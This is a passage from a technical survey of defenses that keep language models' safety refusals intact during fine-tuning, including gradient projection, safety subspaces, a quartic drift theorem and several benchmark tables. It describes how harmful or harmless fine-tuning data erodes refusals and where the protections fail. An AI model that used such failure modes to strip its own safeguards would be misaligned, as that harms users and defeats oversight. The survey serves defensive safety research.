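Otherwise they leave g_user unchanged. In both cases they then add the safety gradient, so the update is g′_user + ρ g_align. The first part is the same idea as Gradient Episodic Memory with one old task, and the second part is additional safety training.

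On Gemma-3-4B, with 5% to 25% harmful examples mixed into a sentiment dataset, SafeGrad reduced the average attack success rate from 49.4% to 4.0%, while accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. Twenty safety examples worked about as well as 200. These results may overstate how well the method works, because the harmful training examples, the safety examples and the test prompts all came from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails.

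The projection itself removes very little. The cosine between the two gradients was −0.16 when all the customer's data was harmful and −0.05 when a quarter of it was. The projection removes a share of g_user's squared length equal to the square of the cosine, or 2.6% and 0.25%. On entirely harmless data the cosine was +0.02, so on average the gradients did not conflict and there was nothing to remove. If harmless data still erodes refusals in such a case, SafeGrad can prevent it only through the added safety gradient.

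The choice of safety loss also matters. SafeGrad's default loss measures how far the model's output probabilities on the safety prompts have moved from those of the original model. With 20% harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 54.1%, and mixing safety examples into the data gave 32.7%. SafeGrad gave 11.7% with a loss that trained the model to produce the stored refusals, and 4.4% with the default loss.

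The default loss cannot constrain the first step. It is zero when the model still matches the original, and since it can't be negative, its gradient, g_align, is also zero there. Once the weights have moved by a small Δ, g_align is approximately FΔ, where F is the Fisher information on the safety prompts. From then on, g_align points along the drift that has affected the outputs most, and the projection stops the customer's data from adding to it. So SafeGrad mainly corrects drift that has already begun.

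Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, protect a small subspace instead of one direction. They report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, that the gradients of ordinary tasks spread over many more directions, and that the two often conflict. Full projection would replace the task gradient g with g − UUᵀg, where the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the safety subspace. Their method, SPF, removes only the components that conflict with safety. They report that SPF recovers nearly all of the original model's safety and maintains task performance, even with adversarial data.

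SPF's premise and SafeGrad's cosine of +0.02 on harmless data can both be true, because an average gradient may be neutral toward safety overall while still conflicting with it along some directions. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of zero but point in opposite directions along the second axis.

Most of these results come from a single fine-tuning run on data with harmful examples mixed in. This is a harder test than harmless data because the damage is larger, but also an easier one because the conflict that the methods look for is larger too. Fine-tuning settings also vary a lot between papers, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that earlier work chose them almost at random, which makes it hard to compare protection methods.

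### Directions from activations

*SaLoRA* (2025) starts from what a layer computes. It feeds the model a few harmful requests with safe responses, records the layer's outputs and finds their main directions, U_C. It then places a fixed matrix after the adapter. If the adapter is AB, with B reading the layer's input as in O-LoRA, the update becomes

$$\Delta W = (I - U_C U_C^\top)\,AB$$

*SaLoRA* prevents the adapter from changing the layer's output along U_C for any input, but the adapter can still change the rest of the output on a harmful request. Gradient Projection Memory instead preserves the whole output, but only for inputs in the protected subspace. *SaLoRA* reports that safety survives fine-tuning with satisfactory performance on the new task.

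*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) focuses on a single direction. In many chat models, the hidden states for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones along a direction r that strongly affects whether the model refuses. The paper's method, ProCon, leaves the weights free and penalizes changes in how far each training example's hidden state h extends along r. In its simplest form, the loss is

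$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\bigl(r^\top h_\theta - r^\top h_{\theta_0}\bigr)^2$$

where θ₀ are the weights before fine-tuning. Values of α around 0.1 or 0.2 usually reduced the safety loss without lowering task performance. The refusal direction drifted most sharply in the first pass over the data, and a strong penalty early in training worked better than a constant one.

Harmless instructions mostly fall on one side of the refusal direction, so a penalty computed on them measures little of what happens on the other side, where the harmful requests are. ProCon has this problem, as would any method that relies on the customer's own data. The paper therefore broadens the range of training examples.

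### Two opposite prescriptions

The six methods define the safety direction differently and then treat it differently.

| Method | Source of the direction | Treatment of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Chat weights minus base weights | Keeps the part along it, in selected layers |
| AsFT | Chat weights minus base weights | Penalizes everything orthogonal to it |
| SafeGrad | Current gradient on safety examples | Removes the part that opposes it |
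| SPF | Low-rank subspace of safety gradients | Removes the parts that conflict with it |
| SaLoRA | Layer outputs on harmful requests with safe responses | Removes the part that changes the output along it |
| ProCon | Refusal direction in the hidden states | Penalizes movement along it |

Safe LoRA and AsFT treat movement along the alignment direction as safe and other movement as dangerous. SafeGrad and SPF block only movement that conflicts with the safety gradient. In a model with a million weights, SafeGrad blocks at most one direction at each step, while AsFT penalizes 999,999.

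These rules may be compatible because they refer to different objects. The difference V is the net change that alignment training made to the weights, while a gradient is the direction in which the safety loss changes fastest at the current weights. The two need not point in the same direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, and alignment training moved it from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Let the safety loss be

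$$L = \tfrac12 (w_1 - 1)^2 + 50\,w_2^2$$

If a customer's data has pushed the model to (0.8, 0.1), the safety gradient there is (−0.2, 10), which lies almost entirely along w₂. SafeGrad and AsFT then give nearly the same protection. SafeGrad will prevent further drift along w₂, and AsFT will penalize it because w₂ is orthogonal to the path that alignment took.

Swapping the coefficients gives the loss 50(w₁ − 1)² + ½w₂², whose gradient at the same point is (−20, 0.1). SafeGrad will now stop the model from retreating along w₁, but AsFT will allow that movement and penalize movement along w₂, which hardly affects safety. AsFT's rule therefore depends on safety being insensitive to movement along the path that alignment took, which Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest is the case.

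Another weakness of keeping updates within a subspace is that a subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it. The update −V would turn the chat model back into the base model and undo all of its safety training. Yet −V lies entirely within the column space of V, so a true projection would keep all of it, and AsFT would not penalize it. Harmful fine-tuning does not seem to move in this direction, given the tiny cosines that Yang and colleagues measured. Still, a method for preserving safety should not allow this update, especially if Ji and colleagues are right that further training pulls models back toward their pretrained behavior.

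Yang and colleagues also offer a version of AsFT that follows nearly the opposite rule, for models whose base weights are unavailable. They train on harmful data to find a single harmful direction, then guide fine-tuning toward updates orthogonal to it. Averaged over five dataset sizes, this reduced the attack success rate from 14.8% to 9.0%. The standard version, which penalizes updates in nearly every direction, reduced it to 3.2%.

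In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared the two prescriptions directly, in settings that have little to do with refusals. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on other subjects. They also trained a small Gemma model on math problems in which the user was always right, which made it more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods on the medical data, and did so badly in the math setting that they left it off the plot. Projecting task gradients to be orthogonal to gradients on alignment data gave the best combination of math skill and honesty in that setting, though results varied widely across six random seeds.

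Azarbal and colleagues suggest that Safe LoRA failed on the math data because V, the difference between chat and base weights, reflects all the training between the two. That training teaches refusals, but it presumably also makes models more sycophantic. If so, V would point toward both refusal and sycophancy, and keeping updates along V would produce some of each.

### A test of separability

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether any of these directions are specific to safety. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they applied a singular value decomposition to the difference between the aligned and base weights and took the k strongest output directions, U_k. To try to isolate safety, they also trained the base models only on safe responses and decomposed the resulting change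 in weights.

They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 math problems, on 4,000 harmful examples, and on a contaminated mixture of math with 20% harmful examples. From each finished update they kept one of two parts:

$$\Delta W_{\text{parallel}} = U_kU_k^\top\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{orthogonal}} = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta W$$

Safe LoRA is designed to keep the parallel part, and removing the alignment directions leaves only the orthogonal part. For comparison, the test was repeated with k directions drawn at random from the same decomposition, and again with k directions from a random matrix.

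Neither useful nor harmful data concentrated the update in the alignment directions. Keeping half of the directions kept about half of the update's squared length in both cases, whether those directions were the strongest or random ones. But keeping the strongest directions preserved more of the gain in math, and more of the harm, than keeping random ones. The part of a harmful update along the alignment directions was therefore especially harmful, which contradicts Safe LoRA's premise.

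The table shows the same pattern for the contaminated data. Accuracy is on math problems, and harmfulness is a score from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 47%, 1.55 | 61%, 1.47 | 74%, 1.30 |
| Random half of the directions | 52%, 1.68 | 64%, 1.57 | 75%, 1.48 |
| Strongest half | 55%, 1.80 | 65%, 1.69 | 75%, 1.60 |
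| All | 60%, 2.16 | 73%, 1.99 | 81%, 1.96 |

Differences of a few points here may not mean much. For the 3B model, keeping 99% of the directions gave 69% accuracy, compared with 73% for keeping all of them, and the last 1% seems unlikely to matter that much.

Removing the alignment directions from the contaminated update also failed to reduce harmfulness without reducing math accuracy. As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more of these directions, harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, but accuracy fell faster. Removing random directions would therefore have been a better way to reduce harm in a finished update.

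They next compared the updates themselves. If Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the main directions of two updates, with k₁ and k₂ columns, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The overlap is 1 when one subspace contains the other and 0 when they are orthogonal. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. All the pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most in the aligned models, and the useful and safety updates overlapped most in the models trained only on safe responses. This is evidence against a region of the weights dedicated to safety, because alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both change such a region and so overlap more with each other than with useful updates such as those from math training. The results held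 for individual layers and when the method of safety training changed.

Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the hidden states produced by 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The states from the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from the math prompts. The researchers conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that defenses based on subspaces face a fundamental limit.

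### What the separability tests leave open

The overlap of hidden states does not rule out a refusal direction of the kind ProCon uses. For example, harmful prompts might produce the states (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The main direction of both groups is the first axis, so the overlap of their main directions is 1, but the sign of the second coordinate separates the groups perfectly. A small but consistent difference can determine whether a model refuses and still contribute almost nothing to a measure based on energy.

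The tests on weights have a different limitation, because Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions only after training had finished. When a trainer applies the constraint at every step, the model can learn the task another way. In the earlier example with two weights, projected steps still eliminated the new error completely, although the weights had to move further. Removing directions afterward therefore probably overstates how much the constraint would limit useful learning. It may also overstate how much the constraint would protect safety, since the model can learn from harmful examples another way too.

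The subspaces were also all based on weight differences, so the results are direct evidence against Safe LoRA and similar methods. They are less direct evidence against SafeGrad, which follows a new gradient at every step, or against protecting a subspace built from the layer inputs that harmful requests produce. Gradient Projection Memory doesn't need the protected directions to be used only for safety. If math problems use the same directions, it still preserves the refusals, but the model learns math more slowly.

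This distinction helps reconcile the results with AsFT's safety basin. Yang and colleagues moved the weights along V itself, which is one direction among the 16.8 million in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. A subspace made from the strongest 1% of V's output directions includes 41 output directions, each of which can combine with any of the 4,096 inputs, so it allows 167,936 independent ways to change the weights. V can be a safe direction to move in even if many of the directions in that subspace are not.

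### The evidence for a small safety subspace

Other researchers have found that the part of the model that matters for safety is small. *LSSF* (2026) restores safety in fine-tuned models using only the principal components of their safety vectors. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a few singular directions hold most of the energy in safety gradients, and that the gradient from one general refusal example closely approximates the gradient from a whole batch. Training on that single example restored refusals in several model families.

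Safety gradients have low rank partly because of how gradients are computed. Each token contributes one product δxᵀ to a layer's gradient, so the gradient from a 50-token conversation has rank at most 50, however wide the layer is. Refusals also tend to begin with the same few words, which is another reason to expect low rank. Zhang and colleagues provide more informative evidence. They found that gradients from ordinary tasks spread over many more directions than safety gradients did.

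But safety could occupy a small subspace that other tasks also use. A five-dimensional subspace is low-rank even if every math problem depends on the same five dimensions. *LSSF*, *Safety at One Shot* and Zhang and colleagues provide evidence about how many directions safety uses. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether other tasks use those directions too, so all of these results can be true at once.

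The repair experiments show that moving along a few directions is enough to restore refusals. But to protect refusals, a trainer needs to know every direction that could destroy them, and there may be far more of those. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* is consistent with this. It finds that fine-tuned models keep the overall shape of their loss on harmful content, which suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. Easy repair is therefore weak evidence that protecting a small subspace would have prevented the damage.

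Some separation does seem possible in the reverse case, where general ability is protected during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OGPSA, a method that computes gradients on small helpfulness and truthfulness datasets and removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in the subspace they span. Ordinary safety training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 3.3% to 0.8%, and its instruction-following score from 64.3% to 57.3%. With OGPSA, the model scored 3.6% and 63.0%. It also kept most of the safety gain, scoring 87.4% on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 90.5% without projection and 44.8% before training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies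 the same idea to reinforcement learning. So at least some of the interference between safety and ability lies in a few directions that training can avoid. But it may be easier to protect a few measured skills from safety training than to protect refusals from whatever a customer wants to teach the model.

### Why redundancy favors constraints on behavior

An argument from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gives a reason to doubt constraints on internal weights in general. Large models are redundant, so many different weight changes can produce the same change in behavior. If a constraint blocks some of these weight changes, training can use others.

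Training can remove a refusal without changing the weight that produces it. Suppose a layer has weights (1, 0), a harmful request produces the input (1, 1), and an output of 1 makes the model refuse. The refusal depends entirely on the first weight, but freezing that weight doesn't protect it, because training can lower the second weight to −1 and bring the output to 0.

The constraint ΔWx = 0 doesn't have this gap. For the input (1, 1), the changes in the two weights must add up to zero, so the output stays at 1 whichever weights move. The redundancy argument is therefore strongest against methods such as AsFT, which protect a particular location or direction in the weights. It is weaker against methods that protect what the layers compute on harmful requests, as long as they cover every layer that training can change.

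## Why a fixed projection can fail as the model moves

Most projection methods measure the protected directions once, before training starts. Those directions describe the original model, but training moves the weights away from it. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue that such protection can fail even when the first update avoids every direction that refusals depend on. An earlier version, from February 2026, made the stronger claim that projection into a null space protects only temporarily, before curvature bends training back toward the sensitive directions.

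### Three conditions and a fourth power

Let θ* be the weights of the safety-trained model and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For a small Δ, the safety loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

where F is the Fisher information on safety examples. There is no first-order term because the loss here measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, so it starts at its minimum of zero.

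If F has only a few large eigenvalues, only a few directions matter for safety, and a random update will barely move the model along them. With 1,000 such directions in a model of 8 billion weights, a random update has on average one eight-millionth of its squared length along them. Yet harmless fine-tuning often damages refusals, which would be rare if its updates were random. The proposed explanation is that real updates are not random and that their direction changes during training.

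Let P project onto the sensitive subspace, the span of the d leading eigenvectors of F. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at θ*, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, so that Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along g. The Alignment Instability Condition then has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
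2. Initial orthogonality: the first gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, or ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for a small ε.
3. Curvature coupling: movement along g turns the gradient toward the sensitive subspace, or ‖F^{1/2}PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The rest of the argument follows the path of gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights start with velocity −g and acceleration Hg, so

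$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

The second condition makes the first term nearly harmless. The third says that the next term does reach the sensitive subspace, where it causes a drift of at least about γt²/2, weighted by F. The safety loss is half the square of that:

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Training for twice as long therefore multiplies the drift by 4 and the safety loss by 16. A model on such a path would look stable for a while and then fail quickly. (The February version states the law with an extra factor of λ, but the F^{1/2} in the third condition already accounts for it.)

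### A drift that starts at zero

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the task loss be ½(x − 1)² + cxy and the safety loss ½λy², with both weights starting at zero. The task gradient is

$$(x-1+cy,\; cx)$$

which is (−1, 0) at the start. The first step therefore changes only x, and safety does not depend on x. But once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the task loss, and training begins to do so. To leading order, x ≈ t and y ≈ −ct²/2, so the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8.

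With λ = 100 and c = 0.2, y is about −0.001 at t = 0.1 and −0.004 at t = 0.2. The safety loss rises 16-fold, from 0.00005 to 0.0008.

The quartic law holds for only part of the run, even in this example. If the first gradient had a small component of 0.02 along y, that component would move y by 0.02t, more than the curvature's contribution of 0.1t² until t = 0.2. Much later, x settles near 1 and y falls at a roughly constant rate, so the safety loss grows with t² instead of t⁴. The theorem guarantees a quartic period when its conditions hold, but does not determine how many training steps that period lasts.

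### Projection prevents this drift

The theorem describes training without projection. If the trainer removes the y component of the gradient at every step, y stays at zero, x still moves to 1, and the safety loss ½λy² never rises. Curvature still gives the gradient a y component, but projection removes it each time. In any number of dimensions, if no step has a component in a fixed subspace, the sum of the steps has none either, however strongly the task loss curves.

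The second condition is therefore much weaker than projection, because it requires the gradient to be orthogonal only at the first step, while projection enforces orthogonality throughout the run. The February version treats projection as an example of the condition, which would be right only if the trainer projected once and then stopped projecting. Its warning does apply to someone who checks that a dataset's gradient avoids the sensitive directions and then trains without a constraint. Turbal and colleagues' later wording, that static first-order protection "can fail", is easier to defend, because a fixed projection has a different weakness.

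### When the sensitive direction turns

Suppose the safety loss is instead

$$\tfrac12\lambda\,(y-\kappa x^2)^2$$

At the origin, this loss is still sensitive to y and flat along x, so a trainer who measures it there will protect y. But the safe weights now lie on the curve y = κx², and the protected model moves along the straight line y = 0. With λ = 100 and κ = 0.1, moving to x = 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.03, and moving to x = 1 raises it by 0.5, though y never changes.

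Drift into a fixed subspace and rotation of the subspace are thus separate problems. In the first example, the model moved in a sensitive direction, and a fixed projection would have prevented this. Here the model moves only in directions the projection allows, but by the time x reaches 1, the sensitive direction has turned from (0, 1) to (−0.2, 1), a change of only 11 degrees.

The February version limits the turning with a standard result about matrices:

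$$\lVert P(\theta)-P(\theta^*)\rVert \le \frac{2L\,\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert}{\lambda_d-\lambda_{d+1}}$$

Here L limits how fast F changes as the weights move, and the denominator is the gap between the last eigenvalue inside the sensitive subspace and the first one outside it. When the gap is wide, the subspace turns slowly. But if the turn grows in proportion to the distance moved, the departure from the safe curve grows with the square of that distance, and the safety loss grows with its fourth power. In the example the loss is ½λκ²x⁴, so a fixed projection can itself produce a quartic law.

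Re-estimating the direction helps. If the trainer stops at x = 0.5, measures the sensitive direction again and projects onto its complement, the model then moves along (1, 0.1). It reaches x = 1 at y = 0.05, with a safety loss of 0.125 instead of 0.5. Dividing the same journey into N equal stretches, with a new estimate before each, gives

$$\frac{\lambda\kappa^2}{2N^2}$$

so ten stretches reduce the loss to 0.005.

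But a new estimate doesn't restore what the model has already lost. At x = 0.5, the safety loss is 0.03, and from then on even a perfect projection would preserve the slightly damaged behavior. Repairing it requires some reference to the original outputs. The safety gradient there is (0.25, −2.5), so a step against it raises y toward the safe curve. SafeGrad can make this kind of correction because it adds a safety gradient.

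This matters more over many runs. Suppose each run moves x by another 0.5 and the trainer re-estimates the direction only between runs. Each run then takes the model another 0.025 away from the safe curve. After ten runs, the departure is 0.25 and the safety loss is about 3.1, 100 times the loss after one run. If the trainer never re-estimated the direction, the loss would be about 312.

### Drift and turning can cancel

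With the curved safety loss and no projection, both effects operate at once. To leading order, the departure from the safe curve is −(c/2 + κ)t², and the safety loss is

$$\frac{\lambda\,(c+2\kappa)^2\,t^4}{8}$$

If κ = c/2, turning doubles the departure and quadruples the loss. If κ = −c/2, the model happens to drift along the safe curve, so the t⁴ term disappears and the loss grows only as t⁶, even though all three conditions hold.

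So the three conditions do not by themselves guarantee quartic damage. The proof in the February version does not account for this case because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. An appendix adds the requirement that the coupling outweigh the rotation, but the main text presents rotation as a minor correction. An exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real model, but the example shows that calling the damage inevitable was too strong.

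### Which constraints are exposed

Gradients and Fisher information are accurate only near the weights where the trainer measured them. Constraints based on them, such as Orthogonal Gradient Descent, are therefore affected when the directions they protect turn as the model moves. *SafeAnchor* re-estimates its directions after each domain for this reason.

A constraint on layer inputs behaves differently from a gradient-based projection. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and both weights and the old input are 1. The output is then 1, and its gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 1). A gradient-based projection therefore allows movement along (1, −1), but moving the weights to (1.5, 0.5) changes the output to 0.75. Under the constraint ΔWx = 0, neither weight can change, because both layers receive an input of 1. The old output stays exactly the same, but the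 network cannot learn anything.

With an exact null space, the directions that need protecting cannot turn on the inputs it covers. With an approximate one, changes in the early layers alter what the later layers receive, so the directions that need protecting there can turn. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a projector for each layer from harmful prompts and applies it to every weight update. The paper says that this preserves the original alignment throughout fine-tuning, but that follows only if the null space is exact and the constraint covers every layer that can change. The method also constrains activations separately, which gives some protection when those assumptions fail.

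### Experiments on two small models

The experiments in the February version test only part of the theory. They cover two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, each fine-tuned on seven datasets, both in full and with LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA |
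|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| Math, 100 random examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to damage safety | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
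| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

The damage to safety varied widely. Fine-tuning on a hundred math problems made Qwen much more harmful but left Llama almost unchanged under LoRA. Fine-tuning did not always reduce safety, since two of Llama's LoRA runs ended with harmfulness scores marginally below where it started.

For each finished model, the researchers calculated an overlap score, which estimates how much of the weight change lay in directions that safety is sensitive to:

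$$\text{OS} = (R\,\Delta w)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta w)$$

Δw is the change in one weight matrix, flattened into a vector, and R is a random matrix that compresses Δw to 4,096 numbers. F comes from the original model's gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed the same way.

In full fine-tuning, the openly harmful data and the two sets of bad advice had clearly higher overlap scores than the three ordinary datasets. But bad medical advice is itself harmful, so a content filter might have separated these groups too. The selected Alpaca examples are a better test because they look harmless but raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, versus 1.76 for random ones. The overlap score did not clearly separate the selected examples from the ordinary data.

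With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. One suggested reason is that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which would make the original F a poor guide. This limitation is serious because many of the protection methods constrain LoRA adapters.

The score also needs the finished weights, so it cannot warn a trainer before training starts. It tests the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ with F fixed at its starting value, and says nothing about curvature coupling or the growth of the loss over time. The February version calls calculating the second derivatives prohibitively expensive. That is true of the full matrix H, but the third condition uses only the product Hg, which takes one extra gradient to approximate:

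$$Hg \approx \frac{g(\theta^*+hg)-g(\theta^*)}{h}$$

for a small h. A direct test of the coupling therefore looks affordable.

### Drift measured during training

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's weights moved toward danger quickly at first and then slowed, nearly the opposite of the slow start and later acceleration that the quartic account predicts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far the weights moved along two "danger" directions, obtained by training the model on harmful data. The movement quickly reached 6.0, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score kept falling, to below 1.

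The quick start suggests that the gradient pointed partly along the danger directions from the start. In that case, initial orthogonality did not hold, and the drift could begin without curvature. The quartic account could still hold for the Fisher subspace, which is not the same set of directions. The late collapse is consistent with any safety loss that grows faster than the drift. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model leaving a region where small weight changes do little harm.

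*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) also reports an immediate effect, in the model's internal representations. It defines a direction pointing back toward behavior from an earlier, larger phase of training. The cosine between the model's drift and this direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the direction reduced harmfulness at step 100 from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance.

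That experiment is more relevant to projection than the quartic theorem because it tests an actual constraint. A fixed direction remained useful for at least 100 steps. Some of the remaining 8.5% may have been there before fine-tuning, and some may have come through directions the constraint did not cover, so the result does not show whether the sensitive direction turned.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a rival theory that does not use weight geometry. In this theory, the change in alignment depends on whether the new data is closer to the model's aligned answers or to its non-aligned ones. The theory does not require a delay before safety starts to fall. It also predicts that a model will relearn safety faster than it first learned it, because earlier alignment leaves a trace in its output probabilities. This prediction fits the quick recoveries Zheng and colleagues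 observed, which the quartic law does not address.

### Has the geometry changed?

Guo and colleagues measured the Fisher information before and after fine-tuning. In a baseline model, before the alignment step, the largest eigenvalue on safety examples made up 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% on science questions. This gives some support for low-rank sensitivity. However, both their measurement and the one in the February version used only 100 examples, and a Fisher matrix estimated from 100 gradients cannot have a rank above 100, so the comparison with science questions is more informative than the low rank itself.

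Alignment then reduced the largest safety eigenvalues by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the largest safety eigenvalue in the last layer's output-side matrix by a factor of 11.2, compared with about 1.2 for science questions. In the middle layers, the safety eigenvalues fell further.

If these figures reflect real sensitivity, then λ changes during training as well as the direction. A perfect projection would be unaffected, since moving zero distance does no damage at any λ, but a small leak in the last layer would do about 11 times as much damage. However, the increase may be partly a symptom of lost refusals, because Guo and colleagues calculated F from the gradients of refusals, which grow as a model becomes less confident in refusing. Eigenvalues don't measure direction, so these figures are not evidence that the sensitive subspace turned.

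*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* gives a reason to expect the protected subspace to turn little within one fine-tuning run. The paper compares losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning on Dolly, and reports correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 across three models. It also maps the loss around one Llama model along two directions. The pattern of curvature differed by 1.5% on harmful content and by 20.4% on general instructions.

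Two directions are a tiny sample, and a correlation ignores any shift that affects all the examples equally. Refusals can also fail while this structure remains intact. Ordinary LoRA training raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%, even though the correlation on harmful content was 0.995. The result is evidence against a large change in the geometry, but the turn in the two-weight example was only 11 degrees.

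### Methods that use curvature

The same paper uses curvature to repair a model after fine-tuning. The update is approximately

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{task}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}$$

where L_harm is the loss on harmful text, which the repair is meant to raise. Multiplying by the inverse of the task's second derivatives favors directions in which the task loss is flat. The researchers work only with the LoRA weights and approximate the inverse from a series of gradients, which keeps the calculation manageable.

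| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0% | – |
| SaLoRA | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Curvature-aware repair | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. Repair did best on both models, though its loss on the fine-tuning task was slightly higher than with ordinary LoRA. Repair trains directly against harmful text after fine-tuning, which neither Safe LoRA nor SaLoRA does, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from curvature. When the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer, the repaired Llama complied 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% after ordinary LoRA and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

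Guo and colleagues tested a preventive method, ASAM, which steers training toward weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Both ASAM and LoRA reduced the early collapse of refusals, but the protection weakened with more fine-tuning data.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) adjusts its protection during training, using the penalty

$$\bigl\lVert \hat F\odot U^\top\bigl(h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2$$

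where h is a layer's hidden state on a safety example, U holds the protected directions, and F̂ gives each of them a weight. The trainer updates those weights every 50 steps but keeps U fixed. Although the paper calls them Fisher weights, they measure how strongly the hidden states extend along each direction, not how sensitive the outputs are to it.

The penalty's more useful feature may be that it compares the current hidden states with the original ones. In the example with the curved safety loss, a penalty on the change in y − κx² would rise as soon as the model left the safe curve and push it back, without having to follow a turning direction in the weights. The penalty still relies on U to describe the part of the hidden state that matters, and *Anchoring Refusal Direction* found that the refusal direction in the hidden states also drifts during fine-tuning.

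## Safety measured across successive fine-tuning tasks under projection

*SafeAnchor* seems to be the longest test so far of how projection affects a language model's safety, with five fine-tuning tasks in a row. It remeasures the sensitive directions after each task.

### How SafeAnchor works

SafeAnchor constrains LoRA adapters. Before the first task, the trainer collects 500 prompts with good responses, some of them refusals of harmful requests and others helpful answers to harmless ones. For each adapted weight matrix, let δ be a vector of all the adapter's entries. The trainer then calculates

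$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \nabla_\delta \log p(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\delta \log p(y\mid x)^\top$$

The trainer estimates the Fisher information matrix from N = 500 examples. It keeps enough of the leading eigenvectors for their eigenvalues to make up 90% of the total, and uses these eigenvectors as the columns of V.

During training, each task gradient g becomes

$$\hat g = (I - VV^\top)\,g + \alpha\,VV^\top g, \qquad \alpha = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \lambda\operatorname{tr}F\bigr)$$

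Setting α = 0 gives strict projection, and α = 1 gives no protection. The paper sets λ to 0.5, so a matrix gets strict projection only if the trace of F is at least 2. That trace is the average squared length of the gradients on the safety examples, which shrinks when the model already assigns the right responses a probability near 1. With a trace of 0.2, 90% of the gradient in the protected directions would get through. The formula may therefore give the least protection to the refusals the model is most likely to give.

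An anchor loss penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on the safety prompts:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{t-1}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_t(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

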